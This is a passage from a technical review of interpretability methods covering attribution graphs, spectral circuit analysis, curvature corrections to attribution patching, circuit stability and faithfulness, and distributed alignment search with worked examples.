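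More recent work uses transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLP layers with transcoder features to build an attribution graph, which traces how the model arrived at one token on one prompt. They also held the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt, so the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The weight of an edge is the earlier feature's strength times how well the direction it writes, after passing through the intervening layers, matches the direction the later feature reads. The method does not need a corrupted input.

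The edges therefore provide close to the evidence needed for a geometric claim, since they measure whether one direction feeds into another. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces a public library for making these graphs, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends these graphs to a version of Gemma 3 that also processes images.

The graphs still have to account for the transcoders' errors. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the error was 11.5%. When transcoders replaced that smaller model's MLP layers without any correction, its most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that a similar replacement in an image generator preserved the overall composition but often changed textures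 and small objects.

Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by adding the missing part back as error nodes, so that the output matches the original model exactly. But as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, the match holds only for the input used to calculate the errors. The error nodes also have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there.

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph the features explain. Completeness is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter, measuring the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node. One example graph from Ameisen and colleagues had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2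 and Llama 3.2 1B.

Even a high score would not guarantee that the graph contains a particular shape. Each feature is one direction, so an autoencoder or transcoder may divide a circle of months among several features, and the researcher has to group those features to recover the circle. Part of the circle could also lie in the error, which is a vector in the same space. Projecting the error onto the circle's plane would show how much of the circle the features missed.

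Freezing the attention patterns also hides effects that work by changing those patterns. Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends. Similarly, an attribution graph for IOI could show the name movers copying "Mary" to the output, but not the position signal that made them attend to that name.

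The graph also describes a replacement for the model, so its edges need testing in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this by suppressing features and measuring the effect on later ones. The effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. They also changed activations in both models and compared the results, which were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over more layers.

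### Finding task subspaces from paraphrases

Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which Zhang and colleagues developed to find circuits without corrupted inputs, also produces subspaces. It assumes that paraphrases of a prompt require the same computation, so what their gradients have in common should reflect the task.

1. For each of 100 prompts, SCA computes the gradient of the task loss for five paraphrases and averages the five. These are gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its activations.
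2. It groups the weights by layer and type, which gives 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. Within each block, it applies singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, to the 100 averaged gradients. It keeps the fewest directions that account for 95% of their total squared length. These directions span the task subspace of the block.
3. It gives each head or MLP weight matrix a score, which is the product of two factors. One is how consistently the block's gradients point the same way across prompts. The other is how much of the task subspace falls on that unit's weights, adjusted for the number of weights.

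The twelve test tasks were IOI, two versions of greater-than, three of subject–verb agreement, and one each on capitals, people's countries, people's professions, gender bias, pronouns for named people and the colours of objects. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly performance fell as they corrupted the heads each method ranked highest. In GPT-2 small, SCA did better than EAP-IG on four tasks when they corrupted ten heads or fewer. On three others, they had to corrupt 20 to 40 heads to remove about 80% of the effect using SCA's ranking, compared with 5 to 15 using EAP-IG's.

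On IOI, they compared the ranking with the 26 attention heads in the published circuit. All of SCA's top ten heads were on the list, as were EAP-IG's. But SCA did worse over the full ranking, with an average precision of 0.69 compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for EAP and its variants (random guessing would give about 0.18). It ranked the name movers and S-inhibition heads highly but often missed the earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Using more paraphrases did not help, as average precision stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 with anything from 2 to 15 per prompt.

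Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the subspaces could affect the output. In GPT-2 small, restricting the residual stream to a subspace derived from the heads that SCA classified as specific to IOI raised the logit difference by 0.67 on IOI and did not raise it on any other task. In Pythia-160M, the equivalent test had almost no effect on IOI. They therefore describe the subspaces as "interpretive lenses rather than guaranteed mediators".

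These subspaces consist of directions in the space of weights, so they cannot directly confirm a shape found in activations, such as a circle of months. Weights and activations are related, because when a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the gradient for each weight is an input activation times the sensitivity of the loss to one of the layer's outputs. But SCA does not show whether the model uses the plane that contains the circle. Zhang and colleagues suggest using SCA to choose targets for patching with matched pairs of inputs, which would test the activations themselves.

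## How attribution scores and the circuits built on them go wrong

Errors can enter when a researcher scores the edges, averages the scores, chooses which edges to keep or tests the resulting circuit. The corrupted inputs affect all of these steps. An error at any step can leave out a component the model relies on or include one that has little to do with the task.

### When the gradient gives the wrong estimate

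Zhang and Wang worked out how large an error curvature causes in an attribution score. Let a be the activation of one component, δ the change that the patch makes to it, and M the model's performance. Then:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The left side is the true effect of the patch, and ∇M · δ is the attribution score, so the error is ½ δᵀHδ plus the remainder. H is the Hessian, a matrix that lists how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each number in the activation changes. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of δ, so for small patches the Hessian term makes up most of the error.

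Suppose M(a) = a², and a patch moves a from 1 to 3. Performance rises from 1 to 9, so the true effect is 8. The slope at a = 1 is 2, and multiplying it by the change in a, which is also 2, gives a score of 4. The second derivative is 2, so the Hessian term is ½ × 2² × 2 = 4, and adding it to the score gives the true effect of 8.

Zhang and Wang divide the size of the Hessian term by the size of the attribution score to get a reliability score:

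reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M · δ|)

In the example this is 4 / 4 = 1, so the expected error is as large as the estimate. Lower scores are better. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. But only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the score works better as a reason to check a component than as proof that its estimate is wrong.

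The effect of a patch depends on how all the later layers respond to it, as well as on the local curvature of the component, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. Across three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using the local curvature as a correction gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

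### Correcting the estimate

The full Hessian is far too large to compute for a language model, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. The researcher can compute this with one extra backward pass by differentiating the dot product of the gradient and δ. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split δ into several smaller steps and correct each one.

They compared these corrections with a version of integrated gradients that moves one attention head at a time and keeps the rest of the model fixed. With enough steps, that version gives the exact effect of patching the head. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

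| Model and task | No correction | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too slow to run |

The last two methods both take ten backward passes per head. They tied on seven of nine tasks, and the five-step correction did better on the other two. The main advantage of correction is at larger scale. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1 8B, while the one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on models of that size. Correcting only the flagged components reduces this further, and on GPT-2 small's IOI task it gave 97% of the improvement for 28% of the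 compute.

The one-step correction made the estimates much worse on Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for a quadratic approximation. On factual recall, every method still had errors of at least 32% on every model.

The correction can also fail for the same reason as EAP. In the earlier saturation example, the slope and the curvature are both zero at the clean value, so a one-step correction adds nothing to EAP's score of 0. Five steps give −0.8, the same as EAP-IG, because two of them start on the sloping part.

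In the IOI circuit, directly patching one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small gives an effect of 0.77, the seventh largest of all 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the cut-off.

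### How EAP-IG's own errors differ

EAP-IG captures some of the curvature in later layers. But because it moves every activation at once, its scores can still differ from the exact effects of patching.

Suppose performance is the product of two activations, M = a × b, and both are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting a alone lowers performance from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. EAP also scores a at −1, because the slope with respect to a is b, which is 1 on the clean input. EAP-IG instead averages b along the path from 0 to 1. With infinitely many steps, the average is 0.5, so each activation gets a score of −0.5. The two scores add up to the effect of corrupting both activations, but each is only half the effect of corrupting that activation alone.

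This may be acceptable for finding a circuit, where the aim is to choose a good set of edges, but it makes an edge's EAP-IG score a poor measure of how much the model depends on that edge. Zhang and Wang also tested whether their better estimates led to better circuits. On the MIB benchmark, circuits from the five-step correction beat those from EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of six settings. In the sixth, IOI on Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG's circuits recovered much more of the model's performance.

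### Cancellation and attention

A component can affect the output through several paths that partly cancel. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.0 through one path and lowers it by 0.6 through another, for a true effect of 0.4. If the gradient estimate is 0.6 for the first path and correct for the second, the head's score is zero and it drops out of the ranking, even though neither estimate is wildly wrong.

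The weights an attention head gives to different positions must add up to 1, so a patch that reduces attention to one position increases attention to the others. If the others hold similar information, this can hide the importance of the first.

Two methods try to correct these problems:

- **AtP\***, by János Kramár and colleagues, treats the attention calculation separately and drops some gradient contributions to reduce cancellation.
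- **GIM**, by Joakim Edin and colleagues, changes the gradient of the attention weights to remove the part that reflects compensation between positions.

RelP and EAP-GP, the alternatives to EAP-IG described earlier, also aim to improve on ordinary attribution. RelP also keeps the total attribution constant from one layer to the next. None of the four methods is clearly best, partly because they have different aims. Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated the effects of individual heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, although it had done better in a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M. They point out that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits, which is different from estimating each component's effect accurately.

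Switching the attribution method can also change the circuit more than switching the task does. Li and Subramani compared circuits of attention heads and MLP layers found by EAP-IG and RelP. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

### How much circuits change with the data

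Even a perfect estimate of an edge's effect on one pair of sentences may not hold for the next pair. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small by patching it on many inputs. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was typically about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the mean.

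Averaging over inputs removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent inputs has a standard error of about 10% of the mean. This is enough to identify an edge with a very large effect, but many edges score close to the cut-off, so small changes in the average affect which of them enter the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues then extracted circuits with EAP-IG on IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. They changed the data in three ways and measured how much the resulting circuits' edges overlapped. To resample the data, they drew 100 new datasets from the original with replacement. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

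| Change in the data | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same examples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling did much worse than new examples, which is surprising because in theory the two should introduce about the same amount of variation. For IOI on Llama-3.2 1B, the circuits from resampled data also had an average error of 66%, compared with 15% for those from new examples. This suggests that more than the sampling differed between the two experiments. The paraphrase average also leaves out subject–verb agreement. Over the five combinations of model and task tested with both resampling and paraphrases, the average overlap was about 0.43 for resampling and 0.80 for paraphrases.

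Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Of their eight combinations, only subject–verb agreement on GPT-2 small met this standard, with an overlap of 1. But most of those circuits had a single edge, so they had little room to differ. The other seven combinations had overlaps between 0.33 and 0.69.

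### How much circuits change with the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method's settings, such as whether to sum scores across inputs or take their median. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, these changes sometimes produced almost entirely different circuits. They compared seven configurations with the median circuit for each task, and the lowest overlaps were 0.086 on greater-than and 0.071 on IOI.

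These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the circuits had only 3 to 33 edges each. An overlap of 0.071 means that a circuit of nine edges and one of six shared a single edge, and a second shared edge would have raised the overlap to 0.15. The greater-than circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger had contained all of the smaller.

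Most of these circuits also matched the full model poorly. They disagreed with it on 69 to 82% of inputs for IOI and 73 to 76% for subject–verb agreement. Greater-than was the only task where the error was usually about 20%. The low overlaps show that a researcher can't trust a very small circuit from a single run, but they don't show that larger, more faithful circuits would be equally unstable.

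In a broader test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once and extracted 330 circuits for the greater-than task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared, and the rest were left out of every circuit. Seven edges formed a stable core that appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, but half of the 464 appeared in fewer than about 10%.

Two circuits with different edges may also do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distractors and the first five words again, and should then produce the sixth. They used ACDC, the slower method that patches edges directly, to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with separate circuits for common and rare words.

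Circuits from repeated runs on words of similar frequency had an average overlap of 0.79 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest. Yet edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range improved performance on the other ranges by 81 to 97% as much as on that range. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most frequency ranges alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a real difference in small transformers that had learned two separate rules.

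Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. They chose ACDC because EAP-IG did badly on this task. In the larger models, EAP-IG's circuits kept 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size kept 79 to 99%. They note that keeping the top-scoring edges can leave a circuit disconnected, and a greedy search might have narrowed the gap.

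### A different corrupted input asks a different question

Because patching detects only what differs between the two inputs, changing the corrupted input changes what the scores measure.

In the IOI task, when "Sally" replaces the second "John", every head that helps detect a repeated name, record its position or act on it can get a high score. When the first two names swap places instead, a head that signals only that some name has occurred twice will have nearly the same output on both sentences, so its score will be close to zero. Both circuits are correct, but the first includes whatever responds to the repetition, while the second includes only what responds to its position.

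The swapped pair also makes the usual faithfulness score meaningless, even though patching the position signal can change the answer. The right answer is "Mary" in both sentences, so the full model does about equally well on them. The faithfulness formula divides by the difference between those two performances, which is close to zero.

Seth and colleagues recommend corruptions that change the answer. Their software can automatically generate pairs of original and corrupted prompts by swapping the name or phrase that the answer depends on. It can also paraphrase a prompt or add a distraction, but only for testing whether a finished circuit still works. If a researcher tries to use these changes to find the circuit, the software warns that the pair has no useful contrast.

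Some findings hold across different corruptions. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used several kinds of corrupted sequence to study how a protein model detects repeats. The circuits shared a core set of components, but some corruptions produced circuits with additional ones. The strength of the corruption can also matter. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2 small's input embeddings, the circuits changed with the amount of noise, and their overlap varied most at a moderate noise level.

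### Faithfulness depends on how researchers test it

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices in designing a faithfulness test, including whether to replace nodes or edges, at which token positions, and with what values. No two of the seven earlier studies it examines made the same set of choices.

The replacement values determine what the circuit has to supply by itself. If researchers replace activations outside the circuit with zeros, they delete all the information in them, including what is the same for every prompt, such as the fact that a name should come next. Average values or values from a corrupted input preserve this shared information, so the circuit has to supply only what varies. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and how researchers test it.

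Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated each circuit with a strict test, which kept only the edges the method had selected, and a lenient test, which kept every outgoing edge of any node with at least one selected edge. The lenient test gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher, because information could reach the output through connections outside the circuit. Many published circuits have passed only this kind of lenient test. For example, Wang and colleagues described the original IOI circuit in terms of edges but tested it by replacing whole nodes.

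A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the test. EAP-IG selects edges, so the strict test is the appropriate one.

### Are circuits specific to a task?

A circuit can be faithful and stable and still reveal little about a particular task. Li and Subramani's comparison covered IOI, addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions. They used both RelP and EAP-IG. The results below are for circuits that keep the top 10% of nodes in each example.

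Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the circuit for the whole task. The last column compares disabling a task's own circuit with disabling another task's, in both cases by setting the circuit's activations to zero.

| Method and type of node | Consistency (median) | Extra fall in accuracy from disabling the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
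| RelP, heads and MLP layers | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| EAP-IG, neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| RelP, neurons | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Neither type of node produced circuits that were both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder features on Gemma-2 2B and found that they behaved much like neurons.

MLP layers explain much of the result for whole components. They make up about 4% of the nodes in Llama-3.2 3B but as much as 41% of a circuit. EAP-IG's circuits for the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP layers. In Llama-3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the start of the text, which is common in heads that contribute nothing on a given input.

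Disabling so many MLP layers may break the model. If disabling any of the circuits brings accuracy close to its minimum, the difference between circuits will be small even if some of their components are specific to a task. Li and Subramani partly addressed this by also running a test that disabled only the components that one task's circuit did not share with another's. For addition, this removed 95% of the model's accuracy on that task and 25% of its accuracy on the others. For the other five tasks, it reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

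These circuits were sets of nodes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the connections between components are more task-specific than the components themselves. A model could use the same MLP layer for two tasks but send its output to different components in each.

### Placing a shape inside or outside a circuit

If a researcher finds a circle of months in the output of an MLP layer, and EAP-IG includes that layer in its circuit for adding months, this is only weak evidence that the model uses the circle. EAP-IG includes many of the same MLP layers in its circuits for unrelated tasks. The evidence would be stronger if the layer were missing from the circuits for comparable tasks that don't involve months, or if disabling it hurt performance on month addition much more than on those tasks. An attention head that appears in only one task's circuit is a better starting point, though EAP-IG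 could still have included it because of something in its output other than the geometry the researcher found.

The corrupted input also has to change the month. If the researcher corrupts "five months after June" by replacing "five" with "two", June stays the same, and a head that only copies the starting month to the final token will get a score near zero. Its absence from the circuit would not show whether the model uses the circle. Replacing "June" with "December" and keeping the rest of the prompt would test that head's effect on the answer.

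Even with the right corruption, a low score is poor evidence that the model doesn't use a shape. The gradient may be flat at the clean input, the effects of two paths may cancel, or another component may take over when the first one fails. The edge may also have just missed the cut-off. To claim that a circle is unused, a researcher should patch its coordinates directly, everywhere they appear, and check that the output stays the same for many pairs of months.

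For either claim, reporting how often an edge appears across resampled datasets, corruptions and settings is more informative than reporting only whether it is in the circuit. For example, the edge from the layer 10 MLP to the logits appeared in 92% of the 330 greater-than circuits, while many other edges appeared in only a few. An edge that appears consistently is worth patching directly, and if patching confirms its effect, the researcher can then test which directions in its activations are responsible.

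## How distributed alignment search tests a hypothesis about a subspace

Once patching confirms that a component matters, distributed alignment search (DAS) can help find which directions in its activations are responsible. The researcher must first propose a small algorithm that the model might be using.

### Causal abstraction

DAS is based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes a more complicated system. Researchers call the algorithm a high-level causal model. It has named variables and a rule for computing each one. For the IOI task, it might have a single intermediate variable, the position of the repeated name:

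1. Store whether the first or the second name occurs again.
2. Answer with the name in the other position.

An alignment matches each variable to a part of the network. For example, the stored position might correspond to one direction in the combined output of the S-inhibition heads.

Many algorithms solve the same task, so a network can give the same answers as an algorithm without implementing it. For example, a different algorithm could store the repeated name itself and answer with the other name. Causal abstraction therefore also requires that corresponding interventions on the algorithm and the network have matching effects.

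For example, let the base input be the usual sentence about Mary and John, and let the source input be the version with the first two names in the opposite order. If we replace the variable's value in the base run with its value from the source run, the two algorithms predict different answers:

| Stored variable | Value in the base | Value in the source | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
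| Position of the repeated name | Second | First | John |
| The repeated name | John | John | Mary |

In an interchange intervention, researchers use activation patching and compare the result with such a prediction. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) likens this to debugging a program by copying a variable from one paused run into another.

In the strictest form of the theory, the causal model and the network must agree for every intervention that the alignment covers. Trained networks rarely meet this standard, so *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) also defines approximate versions, which average the agreement over a chosen set of interventions.

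### The steps of DAS

Earlier researchers assumed that each variable would have its own set of neurons, and they searched through the possible sets one at a time. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS to remove that assumption and replace the search with gradient descent. It works as follows:

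1. Choose a variable from the algorithm, a site in the network (such as one layer at one token), and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and record the activation vector at the site in each run.
3. Rotate both vectors into a new set of coordinates.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
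5. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the run continue.
6. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation to bring the two closer.

DAS repeats this over many pairs of inputs. Only the rotation changes during training, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

The rotation matters only through the subspace that its first k coordinates span. Let R be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span this subspace. If h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, the new activation is:

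h_new = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

RRᵀ projects onto the subspace, so the swap makes the base activation match the source inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. If k equals the full number of dimensions, this becomes ordinary activation patching. Researchers now often learn only R instead of a full rotation matrix, as in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). For a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional activation, this means learning 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144.

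Training minimises a loss over pairs of base and source inputs:

loss(R) = Σ CE(network's output on b after the swap from s, algorithm's output on b after the same swap)

CE is the cross-entropy. For a single predicted answer, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives that answer. If the network gives the predicted answer a probability of 0.5 after the swap, that pair adds 0.69 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

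Researchers usually report the result as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer:

IIA = (number of swaps with the predicted answer) / (number of swaps tested)

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2021) illustrates IIA with a small network that computes logical AND correctly on all four inputs. The network's IIA was only 81.25% under the alignment tested, so a network can get every answer right without matching the proposed algorithm internally.

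A researcher can also measure IIA without any training. For example, if PCA has found a circle of months, the researcher can use the circle's plane as the subspace. DAS instead learns whichever subspace gives the lowest loss, which may not be that plane.

### A worked example with two hidden units

The 2023 paper introduces DAS with another network that computes AND. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true or 0 for false. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

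h₁ = 0.940x₁ − 0.342x₂

h₂ = 0.342x₁ + 0.940x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The network answers "true" if the output is above zero.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then combines them. Suppose we align the first variable with h₁. With a base of (0, 1) and a source of (1, 1), the swap should change the first variable from false to true, so the algorithm's output is "true". But replacing h₁ in the base run with its source value, 0.60, gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network's output is "false".

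Each hidden unit mixes the two inputs. Rotating the hidden units by −20 degrees separates the inputs. The first new coordinate is 0.940h₁ + 0.342h₂, which equals x₁ on every input. Changing it from 0 to 1 in the base run moves the hidden units from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). The output is then 0.08, so the network's answer is "true", as predicted.

This example also shows why IIA needs a baseline. Over all 16 ordered pairs of inputs, swapping h₁ gives the wrong answer only for the pair above, so even the wrong alignment has an IIA of 94%. The algorithm predicts "false" for 12 of the 16 swaps, so a network that always output "false" would have an IIA of 75%.

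A perfect score also does not identify the exact direction. IIA depends only on the answers, so any direction within 3 degrees of the right one gets all 16 swaps right too.

### A hypothesis that held up

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C). The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

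They trained small three-layer networks until the networks solved the task perfectly, including for objects not seen in training. They then tested three hypotheses about what the networks stored. The table shows the best first-layer IIA for each hypothesis; chance is 0.50.

| Stored in the first layer | DAS | Brute-force search over neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 |
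| Whether the left pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The brute-force search considered only groups of adjacent neurons, so it could miss better alignments. When Geiger and colleagues converted the learned rotation into the closest assignment of individual neurons, IIA for the first hypothesis was 0.73, which was higher than the brute-force result but far below 1.00.

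The score also depended on the number of dimensions. In the network with 16 neurons per layer, IIA was 0.88 with one dimension for each pair, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight, which uses all 16 dimensions of the layer. In the third layer, IIA was close to chance at every size, perhaps because the network had already combined the two results into an answer.

These figures come from the pairs used to train the rotation, although the paper also tracks IIA on unseen pairs.

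A subspace could pass this test by storing the two objects in a pair instead of whether they match. If the later layers then compared the objects, swapping both would have the same effect as swapping the result of the comparison. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation and used DAS again inside the left pair's subspace to look for the identity of the first object. IIA was about 0.51, which supports the hypothesis that the first layer had already computed whether the objects matched.

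### A perfect score for the wrong variable

In the second experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the direction of the implication, so "not playing sitars" does not imply "not playing instruments".

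The proposed algorithm uses one variable to store whether the first word implies the second and another to store whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS found a perfect alignment in layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable. The best assignment of individual neurons to these variables scored only 0.51.

But the subspace for implication failed the follow-up test. Geiger and colleagues searched it for the identity of a word and found a smaller subspace with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the original subspace was a "data structure" holding the identities of both words. The later layers could compute from the two words whether one implied the other, so swapping both words had the same effect as swapping that relation.

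The same problem arises in arithmetic. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers. They used 256-dimensional subspaces to test algorithms that stored one number, the sum of two numbers or the sum of all three.

DAS could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, every partial algorithm had an intermediate IIA. The one that stored X + Y had a higher IIA than those that stored the other two sums, perhaps because GPT-2 can attend to X when it processes Y but cannot attend to Z, which comes later.

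The algorithm that stored the total had a perfect IIA at every layer, even the early ones, where the model had not yet added anything. A subspace that holds all three numbers also determines their sum, so swapping its contents changes the answer as predicted. A high IIA for a variable therefore doesn't show that the model has computed that variable yet. Researchers can check by testing the values the variable is computed from at the same site, as Geiger and colleagues did.

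### Boundless DAS

In standard DAS, the researcher must choose the number of dimensions in the subspace. For a 4,096-dimensional activation, trying every size would take thousands of training runs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger et al., 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the subspace's size along with the rotation.

It gives each rotated coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1:

weight of i = sigmoid((i − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − i)/β)

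The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so coordinates well inside the boundaries b₁ and b₂ have weights near 1 and those well outside have weights near 0. A coordinate with a weight of 0.3 takes 30% of its value from the source and 70% from the base. Because the weights change smoothly, gradient descent can move the boundaries. Training gradually lowers β, which pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The final test rounds the weights so that each coordinate is either swapped or left alone.

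Wu and colleagues used distributed alignment search to study Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to output "yes" if the amount was within the range and "no" otherwise. It was right 85% of the time.

Suppose the base asks whether $2.00 is between $3.50 and $8.50, and the source asks whether $4.00 is between $1.00 and $6.00. If Alpaca stores whether the amount is above the lower limit, the swap changes that value from false to true. Since $2.00 is below the base's upper limit, the answer should change from "no" to "yes".

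They tested four algorithms that all solve the task:

| What the algorithm stores | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

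The first two did much better than the others, especially compared with their baselines. They slightly exceeded Alpaca's accuracy, which can happen when a swap corrects a mistake. The subspaces needed only 5 to 10% of the dimensions at the sites where the method succeeded.

These subspaces also worked in new settings, which is the best evidence that they were more than a product of the training pairs. Wu and colleagues trained one alignment on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, where its highest IIA was 0.95. In one further test, they added irrelevant text before the instructions, and in another they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The highest IIA was 0.83 in both, close to Alpaca's accuracy of 84%. With the new answer words, the alignment worked less well at the final token in the last few layers, where the model was presumably computing which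 word to output.

On prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the highest IIA was still 0.71. This suggests that the model uses much of the same process even when it fails.

Researchers still use Boundless DAS. For instance, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to study how models choose the right pronoun for a person.

### Finding the right tokens and separating attributes

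In DAS and Boundless DAS, the researcher must choose which tokens' activations to change. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to automate this choice. The hypernetwork takes a description such as "the country of a city", reads the model's activations on both prompts, and selects the tokens and the subspace for the swap.

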